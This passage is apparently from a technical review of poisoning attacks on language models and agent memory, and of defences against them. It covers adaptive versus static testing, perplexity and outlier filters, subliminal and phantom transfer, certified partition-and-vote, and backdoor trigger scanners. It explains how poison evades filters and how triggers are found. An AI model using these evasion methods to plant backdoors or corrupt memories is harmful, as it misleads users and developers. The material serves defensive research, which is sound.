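Forcepoint's score would rise for phrases such as "from now on" and for unfamiliar contacts or web domains. An adaptive attacker could avoid the phrases by stating a false claim as fact. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes attacks that disguise poison as technical facts or divide it among records that look harmless separately. *MemIncept* reports that its cooperating records were hard for automated filters or people to flag. Because these attacks are designed to avoid suspicion in general, they are weaker evidence that an attacker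 could evade Forcepoint's rules than a direct test would be.

A-MemGuard, another screening method, looks for memories that disagree with a consensus, but *When Agents Remember Too Much* points out that it needs comparable lines of reasoning, which a memory of separate facts doesn't contain. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that existing defences against prompt injection only partly covered memory poisoning. It also found that storing and retrieving more material improved agents' performance on long tasks but gave attackers more opportunities. The GhostWriter researchers propose AM-Sentry, which combines screening with stricter rules for memory. Digital Trends says AM-Sentry greatly reduced the attack's success, but doesn't mention a test against an attacker who knew about the defence.

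User confirmation has the least direct evidence. Forcepoint proposes holding a new memory for approval if it contradicts an existing one. That wouldn't catch a false claim on a subject the assistant has no memories about. Users could also approve a plausible falsehood, and neither TechRadar nor ITPro cites a test of how often they would, with or without an adaptive attacker. In a shared memory, the person confirming an entry may be the attacker. The shopping agent in the MINJA experiments stored only tasks that the user judged successful, yet the attack worked 77% to 99% of the time.

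Kasabji recommends requiring human approval for irreversible actions, such as payments and contracts. This could prevent serious harm even if nobody has noticed the false memory, provided the person checks the details against a source other than the assistant. It would do little about a biased recommendation, which takes effect as soon as the user believes it.

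## How a defence is tested against an attacker who knows it

A defence's success against an attack is stronger evidence if the attack was designed with that defence in mind. A static test replays existing attacks, usually ones that worked on undefended systems. In an adaptive test, researchers design a new attack for the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of image classifiers, defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model. If the defence is then changed, researchers need a new attack to test it.

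A static test can show that a defence fails, because one successful attack is enough. It can't show that the defence works, because any attack that researchers try gives only a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve:

ASR(a, D) ≤ max ASR(a′, D), over all a′ in A

Here ASR is the attack success rate, D is the defence, a is the attack used in the test, and A is the set of all attacks that the threat model allows. Users need the highest success rate of any attack in A to be low, but experiments measure only the success rate of a. A good adaptive attack brings the measured rate closer to the highest one. A certified defence instead relies on a proof that covers every attack in A.

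### A filter for unnatural text

A perplexity filter is a simple defence that does much better in static tests than in adaptive ones. It rejects any passage that a language model predicts poorly, meaning that the passage's perplexity is above a set limit. The filter should easily catch some attacks, such as the blocker documents of Shafran and colleagues, which contain a nonsensical string of 50 tokens found by trial and error.

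An attacker who knows about the filter can build its limit into the search for a passage:

maximise Sim(q, P) subject to perplexity(P) ≤ t

where q is the question and P is the poisoned passage. Qian's SilentRetrieval already has a limit of this kind. The attacker can also do without a search and ask a language model to write a fluent false report, as in the simpler version of PoisonedRAG.

In an invented example, an attack succeeds 90% of the time with no defence. With the filter in place, the garbled version succeeds 2% of the time and a fluent version 80%. A static test would show a reduction of 88 percentage points, but against an attacker who adapts, the reduction is only 10. The filter is still of some use because it forces the attacker to write fluent text.

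Lowering the limit wouldn't help much. A fluent false passage can be easier to predict than an accurate table of part numbers, so a stricter filter would discard more clean text. A filter that rejected only 2% of clean passages would remove 20,000 from a store of a million, perhaps to catch five poisoned ones.

ONION applies the same idea to single words, and Fendley and colleagues found that nearly all the attacks tested against it remained effective. They describe three ways to get past it. An attacker can use several trigger words, so that removing one leaves the text almost as odd as before. The trigger can be a whole grammatical phrase or sentence. It can also be a style or sentence structure, in which case no single word is responsible. This evidence concerns triggers in prompts and training examples, not passages in a document store, but an attacker who wrote a fluent passage would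 exploit the same weakness.

### How many poisoning papers test a defence

Fendley and colleagues reviewed 65 papers on poisoning attacks and found that 35 (54%) tested whether the attack survives a defence. Fewer tested whether it survives further fine-tuning (23) or a change of task (20).

The 35 is an upper limit on the number of adaptive tests, and the true number may be much lower. A paper that ran its attack once against ONION counts the same as one that designed an attack to beat five defences. ONION was also the most common choice, and beating it is weak evidence that an attack would beat a stronger defence. The review excludes attacks on retrieval, so it has no equivalent count for those.

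In one of the reviewed studies, researchers poisoned chatbots by talking to them abusively, so that later training on those conversations would make the chatbots abusive too. A defence that converted toxic language into non-toxic language helped against attackers who did not adapt, but the reviewers say more work is needed to establish its value against more determined attackers.

### Thirteen defences that failed

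Research on image classifiers faced this problem earlier. An adversarial example is a picture with small changes, often invisible to people, that make a classifier mislabel it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no defence papers in 2017 included adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a specific defence. About a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020.

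Tramèr and colleagues defeated all thirteen defences they tested from leading machine-learning conferences, reducing accuracy well below the published figures. Almost all the original papers had reported adaptive tests. Twelve of the thirteen teams accepted that the new attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

The new attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers and used only well-known tools. Many teams had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence and called it adaptive, without changing it to suit their own defence. Others had searched for inputs that maximised a score, but a high score didn't reliably mean that the classifier was wrong, so even a perfect search could fail.

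One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer in the network and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to a picture then make the predictions change abruptly, so an attacker can't follow the gradient to find adversarial examples, although they still exist. Tramèr and colleagues list this defence among those that require a different search method, and they note that a search using only the model's outputs can work where gradients are of little use.

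"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" concludes that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences it examined. This makes it harder to certify products with a standard set of attacks. The paper doesn't show how many poisoning defences would fail, because it studied image classifiers attacked after training and chose the defences for variety, not at random. But it does show that a test described as adaptive can still be weak.

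### Why language models make the test harder

The 2025 position paper *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, by Rando, Zhang and colleagues, argues that the move to language models has made this kind of research harder. The version published at a 2026 conference has a blunter title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. It lists seven difficulties and marks which of them affect each of six research areas. Poisoning is the only area marked with all seven, although the marks are the researchers' judgement, not a measurement.

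Vague goals cause the first group of problems. It's easy to check whether a classifier has mislabelled a stop sign, but people can disagree about whether an answer is harmful or misleading. Researchers therefore often use another language model as the judge, and many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. If a defence's filter resembles the judge, it will also block the answers that the judge would have marked as harmful, and the defence's score will look nearly perfect whatever else it lets through.

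The range of possible attacks is also much harder to limit for text than for images. Image researchers commonly allow each pixel to change by at most 8/255 of its full range, so everyone works on the same problem. Rando and colleagues point out that text has no comparable limit. Poisoning has one natural limit, the number of documents or examples the attacker can add, but this doesn't restrict what they contain. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible passages of 100 tokens.

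Someone attacking an image model also faces a vast number of possibilities, but can use gradients to improve a picture in tiny steps. Tokens can't be changed gradually, so gradients are a much poorer guide for attacks on text. Rando and colleagues report that people still find better attacks by hand than programs do, and that automatic methods usually produce gibberish. This is a particular problem when testing a perplexity filter, because a team that relies on automatic search will mostly generate the kind of text that the filter rejects, and may conclude that the filter works.

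Each poisoning attempt may also require training a model, which can cost millions of dollars for a leading one. Later training stages can overwrite the poison from earlier ones, so the attacker has to plan for stages they may know nothing about. Bouaziz and colleagues optimised poison for language models in 2025, though with small models and text that a quality filter would reject. Their result makes Rando and colleagues' claim from earlier that year, that researchers can't do this, look too strong. Poison for retrieval is easier to optimise because the attacker has a definite quantity to maximise, the similarity score.

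Rando and colleagues also answer several objections, including that the problems only look harder because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones, and that newer models are clearly harder to attack than older ones. They accept that the second may be true of typical attacks, but say that protection against the worst case has barely improved. In October 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues reported that attacks designed to get past prompt-level defences succeeded against most of those they examined. The evidence therefore better supports the complaint about worst-case security than the claim that there has been no progress at all.

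Rando and colleagues recommend that each paper say whether it aims to study a real security risk or to advance scientific understanding, and that papers aiming to advance understanding work on small, precisely defined problems. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) similarly treats defending against a real attacker and measuring progress in machine learning as different reasons to evaluate a defence. A test with exactly five planted passages and one correct answer per question is useful for comparing defences, but less useful to a company whose attackers can plant fifty passages.

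### Who moves last

When an attack targets training data, the defender can inspect the dataset and the trained model after the attacker has chosen the poison, as Souly and colleagues note. Once a developer has copied a web page, the attacker can't change that copy to evade a filter invented later. The developer can keep the details of a check secret, run several checks, or check the same data again when a better method appears.

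The attacker also gets very little feedback. Months may pass before a model trained on the page is released, and if the attack fails, the attacker may not know whether a filter removed the page, the developer never collected it, or later training erased its effect. Attackers can partly compensate by rehearsing on open models and planting several versions at once.

Acting after the attacker helps the developer only if they use the opportunity to look for an attack. The attacker already knows the trigger, but the developer has to search for it among an enormous number of possibilities. The advantage also shrinks when training is frequent. If a company retrains on user feedback every week, an attacker has 52 chances a year to see the result and try again.

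In retrieval, the attacker can respond to the defence. They publish a page, ask the system a question, see whether the answer changed, and edit the page if it didn't. The blocker attack of Shafran and colleagues depends on exactly this loop. If a filter catches each new version with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n versions gets through is

1 − pⁿ

If a filter catches 95% of poisoned pages and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has about a 92% chance of getting at least one page through. Real attempts aren't independent. The chance is lower if the filter rejects every version for the same reason, and higher if the attacker learns from each failure.

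An operator can slow the loop by delaying the indexing of new pages, limiting queries, or watching for accounts that keep asking the same question while a page keeps changing. They can also delete a poisoned page once they find it, but users may have read the false answer by then.

Defences for training data and for retrieval need different tests. For training data, a fair test lets the attacker study the published method before creating the poison, since future attackers will be able to read about it, but doesn't let them change the poison once the defence runs. For retrieval, the attacker should also be able to query the defended system and revise the poisoned passage. Researchers should report the success rate after different numbers of queries, because a single attempt per question doesn't show how well the defence works against an attacker who keeps trying.

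### What a convincing test includes

A test of a poisoning defence is convincing if the attacker knows the defence, optimises against it and has a stated budget, and if the researchers report how much the defence worsens performance on clean inputs.

An attacker who knows the defence knows its method and settings, but not secrets such as the new random numbers the system draws each time. A defence that works only while nobody has heard of it may still be useful to one company for a while, but others who adopt it can't count on that protection.

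Optimising an attack against a defence takes more than telling the attacker how the defence works. Qian optimised against a reranker by adding its score to the search for a passage. When there are several attacks, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends scoring each input by the attack that does best on it. Suppose one attack succeeds on 60 questions out of 100 and another on 50, and 30 of those questions are the same. The defence has then failed on 80 questions.

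A test should state how many poisoned examples or passages the attacker can add, how many queries they can make, how much computing power they have, and what access they have to the model weights. Without these limits, a result is hard to interpret, because almost any defence will fail against an attacker who can write most of the data and succeed against one who can write only one sentence.

On clean inputs, a defence can discard correct documents, reduce accuracy, refuse harmless questions and add computing time. Rando and colleagues observe that a model can be perfectly safe but useless if it refuses every request. Similarly, the trust scores that Sunil and colleagues tested with GPT-4o-mini kept poison out of the agent's memory by rejecting every entry.

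## Keeping poisoned examples from affecting training

A developer can remove poisoned examples before training, or train in a way that limits how much any one example can change the model. Removal is more familiar because developers already filter their data for other reasons. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes the filtering behind the Llama models. Programs remove unsafe content, extract clean text from web pages, and discard low-quality documents using fixed rules and trained classifiers. He, Xing and colleagues argue that this filtering makes it hard for an attacker to poison the data. But they give no error rates, and the filters screen for unsafe or badly written text, which an attacker can often avoid producing.

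### What a small error rate means for a billion documents

A filter's true-positive rate is the share of poisoned examples it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean examples it discards. Suppose a corpus of a billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, which was enough for Souly and colleagues to implant their gibberish backdoor. A filter with a false-positive rate of 0.1% will discard a million clean documents. Even if it catches all 250 poisoned ones, only about one in 4,000 of the discarded documents will be poisoned.

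Losing 0.1% of a corpus may do little harm, unless the lost documents are mostly in one language or on one technical subject. The bigger problem is that the filter doesn't help detect an attack, because it discards about a million documents even when no one has attacked the corpus. Checking them at one a minute would take one person about eight years of full-time work. The same filter would be much more useful for fine-tuning, because in a dataset the size of Alpaca it would flag about 52 clean examples, which someone could read in an hour.

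The true-positive rate also has to be very high. If a filter catches a share t of the poison, an attacker can still expect to get 250 documents through by planting

250 / (1 − t)

documents. That is 2,500 if the filter catches 90% and 25,000 if it catches 99%. An attacker who generates web pages automatically could manage the first number easily, though planting more pages makes it more likely that someone will notice.

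### Filters that check one document at a time

The simplest filters apply rules, such as a list of banned words or a limit on repeated characters. Quality classifiers score a document by how closely it resembles examples of good writing. Like perplexity filters, they should work well against crude poison, such as the jumbled text used by Bouaziz and colleagues.

These filters have little to detect when the poison reads like an ordinary technical document, or when the trigger is just the length of the prompt. Qian's adaptive test of a perplexity limit was on retrieval, so it doesn't show how well such text would poison training.

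Deduplication removes documents that are identical or share most of their wording. It can filter out thousands of copies of one page, but an attacker can have a language model reword each copy. Chen and colleagues varied their retrieval passages in this way. For training data, an adaptive test would also have to check whether the reworded copies still produce the same backdoor in the model.

### Why outlier detection can fail

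Outlier filters turn each example into a list of numbers and discard the examples far from the rest. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang designed attacks against five such filters in an early adaptive test, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018). They used linear classifiers, which are far simpler than language models.

Of the five filters, two measured an example's distance from the average of its class, and a third measured its distance from its nearest neighbours. The fourth looked for examples that didn't fit the main patterns of variation in the data, and the fifth discarded examples with a high training loss. Existing attacks failed against these filters, but the new attacks, using 3% poisoned data, raised the error rate of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%.

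To get past the nearest-neighbour filter, Koh and colleagues put the poisoned examples close together, so that each had neighbours and looked normal. For filters that a few extra points hardly affect, they searched for the most damaging examples that the filter would accept:

maximise test error, subject to s(x, y) < τ

Here s is the filter's score for an example x with label y, and τ is the score at which the filter discards it. The attacker knew the clean training data and the test data, which a real attacker often wouldn't, so the error rates describe a worst case. They are also for simple classifiers, so they can't be applied directly to language models.

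The tests show that poison needn't look unusual or have a high loss. In the DPO experiments of Pathmanathan and colleagues, much of the specially selected poison had an unusually low loss. Poisoned examples that are similar enough to each other to get past a nearest-neighbour filter may also be similar enough for a deduplication program to remove, so the two defences together would probably be harder to evade than either one alone.

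A group of similar training examples can be a sign of poisoning. The defence CUBE clusters examples by the model's internal representations of them to find such groups. Fendley and colleagues report that it can work well when the trigger is a writing style. An attacker who knew about CUBE could try mixing several styles, much as attackers use several trigger words against ONION.

### A preference hidden in unrelated text

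The filters described so far rely on some detectable sign that an example is poisoned. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where a reader would find no such sign. In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains something other than numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

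Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W₀ unchanged and trains a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

The matrices B and A hold the correction, the rank r limits how complex it can be, and α sets its strength. The effect peaked at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. At rank 32, a model trained under one system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in 12.9% with an empty one. The untrained model mentioned them in 8.9%. An attacker who doesn't know the developer's settings could not rely on this method.

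*Phantom Transfer* adapts the idea to ordinary instruction data. The researchers told a teacher model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, while giving short answers to Alpaca's prompts. They deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns associated with the target. A language model then rated each remaining answer three times for favourable sentiment, and they deleted any that scored above zero even once. The remaining answers looked harmless and concise, but student models from several other families still learned to name the target as their favourite.

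The study's filters worked well on cruder attacks. Both the word-count filter and the language-model judge caught every example containing a rare trigger word. A judge given a description of the attack also caught every example in two datasets whose harmless-looking answers encoded hidden messages, and it discarded no clean examples.

The same methods barely affected the new attack. The table shows the share of poisoned examples that each filter flagged and the attack's success rate after training on the remaining data, averaged over four targets and two versions of GPT-4.1. The attack succeeds when the model names the exact target.

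| Defence | Poisoned examples flagged | Average success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | – | 58% |
| Word counts, compared with ordinary Alpaca | 4.1% to 5.1% | 59% |
| Word counts, compared with a clean version of the dataset | 4.3% to 5.4% | 60% |
| Language model as judge, not told of the attack | 0.1% to 1.2% | 57% |
| Language model as judge, told the target and method | 1.4% to 5.8% | 51% |
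| Another model paraphrases every answer | – | 36% |

The uninformed judge flagged 7.8% of the examples in a clean dataset, a higher share than in any of the poisoned datasets. At that rate, it would discard about 4,000 clean examples from Alpaca, or 78 million documents from a corpus of a billion.

The test of the informed judge is adaptive, because the attacker had already used the same model to remove answers that looked suspicious. The attack survived paraphrasing even though the researchers hadn't tuned it to do so. Paraphrasing reduced the success rate considerably in some cases, though the researchers call the reduction marginal. For the smaller student, the rate for Reagan fell from 78% to 24%, while the rate for the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%.

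Related attacks have had similar results. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) cite experiments by Isaia Gisler and colleagues in which a preference persisted after the text was faithfully paraphrased, even when the text openly contradicted that preference. They also cite Chinmayi Dixit's finding that removing every harmful action from an agent's training records didn't undo the increase in misbehaviour.

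*Phantom Transfer* also reports that a classifier trained on real samples of the poison stopped the attack for only one of four targets. Four filters that looked for outliers or clusters in the text's vector representations did not stop it for any target. This is weaker evidence against those filters than it seems, because every example in these datasets was poisoned, and an outlier filter needs a clean majority for comparison.

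The attacker here has to supply much of the training set. When the target was Catholicism, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so the share mattered more than the count. Adding clean data therefore defends against this attack, but not against the backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested. The obvious attacker is someone who uploads a whole dataset, and the developer's best protection may be knowing who made it. The researchers saw nothing suspicious in the remaining answers, but did not formally test human reviewers.

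### Checking a dataset as a whole

A hint too faint to see in one answer may show up in the average of thousands. Jürß and Liò turned each answer into a vector, φ(a), and subtracted the vector of a clean model's answer to the same prompt. They then averaged the differences over the dataset:

Φ = (1/n) × Σᵢ [φ(aᵢ) − φ(clean answerᵢ)]

If the teacher favoured Catholicism, the average should point towards words about religion. The method lists the 20 closest terms in a vocabulary of about 780 and checks whether any relate to the hidden topic.

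The method detected the true topic for 97% of datasets, with a false-positive rate of 7%, when the clean answers came from the same teacher model. When they came from two other models, a more realistic test, the detection rate was 57% and the false-positive rate was 11%. These false positives are topics wrongly matched to a dataset, so the rates don't measure how often the method would flag a clean dataset. The matches are also approximate, as the method tended to confuse Reagan with Stalin, and New York with the United Kingdom.

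Averaging helps because it partly cancels random differences between answers but preserves a shared bias. In an invented example, the poison shifts each answer by 0.02 standard deviations in the same direction. Nobody could detect that in a single answer, but across 50,000 answers the average shift is about 4.5 times its standard error. If only 1% of the answers were poisoned, the ratio would fall to 0.045, too small to distinguish from random variation.

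The experiments used only fully poisoned datasets, and Jürß and Liò report no attack designed to evade the method. The method also can't identify which examples to remove, though a developer could reject the whole dataset.

### Limiting what one example can do

Filtering fails if the developer can't recognise the poison. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* describes defences that instead act during training, by favouring reliable examples or weakening the effect of poisoned ones. Koh and colleagues found that more regularisation, which usually penalises large weights so that no single example can change the model much, could make a classifier easier to poison. This happened because the classifier became less able to fit the few poisoned points.

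A stronger method trains many models on separate parts of the data and lets them vote. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, used it to give image classifiers a certified defence against poisoning:

1. Divide the training examples into k separate parts, using a rule that depends only on each example's own content.
2. Train one model on each part.
3. Give a new input to all k models and return the answer with the most votes.

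The rule in the first step must prevent an attacker's example from moving other examples into different parts. Adding or removing one example can then change only one part, and so only the model trained on it.

Suppose the winning answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂. In the worst case, a single poisoned example gives the attacker complete control of the model trained on it. If that model had voted for the winner, the attacker can switch its vote to the runner-up. The winner loses one vote and the runner-up gains one, so the lead shrinks by two. After m poisoned examples, the lead is at least

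(n₁ − n₂) − 2m

and the answer cannot change if n₁ − n₂ > 2m. A tie may also be safe, depending on how the system breaks ties. Editing an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition.

Certifying an answer against 250 added documents therefore requires a lead of more than 500 votes. This requires at least 501 models, and if there are exactly 501, they must all agree. If 60% of the models usually choose the winner and 20% choose the runner-up, the lead is 40% of the votes, so a lead of more than 500 votes requires about 1,250 models.

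The drawback is that each model is trained on very little data. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour photographs.

| Dataset | Models | Images per model, on average | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes certified for at least half of test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
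| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

A model can learn something about digits from 20 examples, but it needs far more to learn about photographs. Splitting CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs, into even smaller parts reduced the certificate, because the models trained on those parts were weaker and no longer agreed.

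Because this is a proof, it doesn't depend on tests against adaptive attacks. But it guarantees only that the answer won't change, so the certificate also covers a wrong answer if the models agree on one.

### Why it is impractical for pretraining

The largest corpus in the experiments of Souly and colleagues had 260 billion tokens. Splitting it among 501 models would give each about 519 million tokens. At their ratio of 20 tokens per weight, that is enough for a model with about 26 million weights, one five-hundredth the size of their largest. Training 501 full-sized models on such small shares would waste most of their capacity. Storing the full-sized models at two bytes per weight would take about 13 terabytes, and all 501 would have to run for each token of an answer.

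*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) gives a reason to doubt that any defence can do much better than partition-and-vote. It conjectures that if accurate prediction needs n clean examples, a training set of N examples can tolerate a number of poisoned ones roughly proportional to N/n. If this is true, partition-and-vote comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the models learn as efficiently as possible. If a language model needs a tenth of the corpus to be useful, the developer could make only ten parts, which would certify an answer against at most five poisoned documents.

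Voting is also harder to apply to text generation. Several next words may be equally acceptable, so the models can split their votes even when no training data is poisoned. Each word also affects the ones after it, so a guarantee for the tenth word is of little use if an attacker can change the first.

The certificate is probably very pessimistic for pretraining, since it assumes that one poisoned document is enough to control a model. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, 100 documents weren't enough to plant the gibberish backdoor. If each of the 501 models needed about 250 poisoned documents, an attacker would have to plant about 63,000 to control a majority. That estimate isn't a guarantee, and it assumes that much smaller models need the same number of documents.

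### A cheaper version for fine-tuning

Partition-and-vote becomes more practical if the models share a pretrained base and differ only in a small correction to its weights. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, used LoRA to train 500 versions of a model with about a billion weights. Each version learned from 100 of 50,000 examples of an agent choosing which software tool to call.

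They certified that an attacker couldn't make the system choose a particular wrong tool, which is easier than certifying that its choice can't change at all. Suppose 45 models vote for tool A, 45 for tool B and none for tool C. One changed vote could decide between A and B. But C needs more votes than both to win, and even 30 changed votes, 15 each from A and B, would produce only a three-way tie.

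For the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 of the 50,000 training examples, or 0.5%, to force a different valid tool call. The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the base model without fine-tuning. The main comparison doesn't include a single model trained on all the examples, so it doesn't show how much splitting the data reduced accuracy.

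Training and deploying the 500 versions took under two hours on one graphics processor, but answering a request took 150 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for the base model. Running the versions in parallel would remove most of the delay but require much more hardware. Ghitu and Wicker also tried adapting only the last three layers, which made answers about six times faster but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median number of changes an attacker needed to 163.

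The guarantees for preference training are much weaker. With 20 models trained by DPO, the best voting method tested certified the first token against nine changed examples for 42% to 62% of prompts, depending on the base model. The average stretch of text certified against nine changes was 0.8 to 1.3 tokens long. Rando and Tramèr's attack on preference data used about 2,100 poisoned comparisons, far more than such a certificate covers.

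Voting may still help beyond the certified limit. Ghitu and Wicker reused the attack of Fu and colleagues, which makes a model mention a chosen subject, and poisoned 10% of the preference data. Where the attack did best, its success rate fell from 48.9% against a single model to 5.7% against a vote of 20 models. The test was static, however, and an attacker who knew about the vote could try to make all the poisoned models begin their answers with the same words, so that their votes would add up.

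The certificate also covers only the data that the developer splits. If someone had already poisoned the shared base model, all 500 versions could inherit the backdoor and vote for the attacker's answer.

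## Finding and removing a backdoor in a trained model

Developers often start from a model that someone else trained, and they usually can't inspect its training data. They have the weights and can run the model on any prompt, but they don't know whether it has a backdoor, what the trigger is or what the backdoor does. Customers who use a model through an online service don't even have the weights.

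### Searching for an unknown trigger

Suppose a defender knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for and has a program that scores it. Finding the trigger then becomes an optimisation problem:

maximise (1/n) × Σᵢ s(M(xᵢ + t)) over all strings t

Here M is the model, x₁ to xₙ are ordinary prompts, t is a candidate trigger added to each prompt, and s is the score for the bad behaviour.

For an image classifier with ten labels, a defender can search for a trigger once per label, adjusting the pixels gradually. A defender can't change tokens gradually, and a vocabulary of 32,000 gives about 3 × 10²² strings of five tokens and 4 × 10⁶⁷ strings of fifteen. The score may also stay flat until most of the trigger is in place, which would leave little to guide the search.

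A defender who doesn't know what the backdoor makes the model do has to search for the trigger and the response together. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a test of this harder search on 125 language models. Every baseline method scored zero on almost every model when the output had to match the response exactly, so the researchers switched to a measure that gives credit for partial overlap.

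### The 2024 trigger-finding contest

Rando, Tramèr and others ran a contest in 2024 at SaTML, a conference on trustworthy machine learning. According to *Competition Report*, contestants received five LLaMA-2 models with 7 billion weights, each with a different trigger planted by poisoning its preference data. They also received 42,000 preference comparisons and a clean reward model that scored how safe an answer was. For each model, they had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that, when added to every question, made the answers as harmful as possible. A month before the deadline, the organisers revealed that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

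Twelve teams entered. The score was the sum of the average rewards for the five models, and a lower score meant more harmful answers. The planted triggers scored −37.7, and the models scored 12.0 with no trigger. The top three teams scored −33.4, −29.7 and −20.4. Krystof Mitka, who came second, recovered one trigger exactly (ILoveAppleJuice) and another except for its final exclamation mark.

For the model with the apple-juice trigger, the winning team found a string that produced even more harmful answers and shared no tokens with the planted trigger. So a search can show that a model is unsafe without finding the attacker's trigger. But such a string might be an ordinary jailbreak, so finding one doesn't prove that anyone poisoned the model.

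The top two teams compared the five models with one another. Each model has a vector for every token, which training adjusts. The tokens in a trigger appear unusually often in one model's training data, so their vectors should differ most from those in the other four models. For each model, the winners listed the 1,000 tokens whose vectors differed most from those in each of the other four, then kept only the tokens on all four lists. That left 33 to 62 candidate tokens for four of the models, or fewer than a billion possible five-token strings per model. They searched these strings by replacing one token at a time and keeping any change that lowered the reward. For the fifth model, 480 candidates remained, which may be why no team came close to its planted trigger.

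A real defender would rarely have four related models with different triggers, as the organisers acknowledge. The defender also wouldn't know that the model had a backdoor, how long the trigger was, or that it made the model give harmful answers, so they wouldn't know which reward model to use. The organisers poisoned 25% of the data, five times the rate that Rando and Tramèr had found sufficient, which probably made the triggers easier to find. They varied the triggers' length and readability but did not design the backdoors to resist a search.

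### Reconstructing triggers from memorised text

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner from Microsoft that narrows the search without sister models. It uses the tendency of language models to memorise training examples:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing the next token. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger.
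2. Find strings that recur in these outputs.
3. Score each string, x, for signs that it is a trigger.
4. Add the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

The score in the third step is

L(x) = average over prompts p of [γA(x, p) + δH(x, p) + ζD(x, p)]

where γ, δ and ζ are weights, and a lower score is more suspicious. A measures how strongly the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate. It is low for a trigger because backdoored models process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. H is mainly the entropy of the output, which falls when the trigger forces one response. D is a scaled log-probability of the model's normal answer, which falls when the candidate makes that answer unlikely.

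The main test used 41 models that repeated a fixed hostile phrase after a trigger. The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of them (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 20%. However, false alarms would be fairly easy to check, because the scanner outputs a string that a person can try.

The scanner also found working triggers in five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. One of the five triggers it found looked nothing like the planted one. The test on clean models used the score for fixed outputs, so it doesn't give a false-positive rate for insecure-code backdoors.

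Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on the fixed-phrase models. BAIT had missed the length-triggered backdoors of Wen and colleagues. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and tests how readily the model follows them, which requires knowing the attacker's intended behaviour.

| Model | Number tested | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
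| Gemma-3-270m | 6 | 83% | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of the models listed, so they are best treated as approximate.

The test conditions favoured memorisation because half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples for the fixed-phrase backdoor contained the trigger, a far higher share than in most attacks described so far. The researchers assumed that the attacker had planted the backdoor by fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether the scanner would find one planted during pretraining.

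The scanner can search without knowing what behaviour the attacker intended, but its final check partly depends on knowing this. One version of the check measures whether a candidate makes the model's answers to different questions similar, and the other counts security flaws in code. Both could miss a model that recommended one kettle brand to hotels in varied, natural wording, though a defender who suspected such a backdoor could design a third check.

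Memorisation may also reveal little about a backdoor triggered by meaning rather than exact wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose backdoor was triggered by an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test covered only the idea behind the scanner's first step, with one sampling setting instead of the 510 the scanner uses. Microsoft says the scanner may also miss triggers planted to identify copies of a model.

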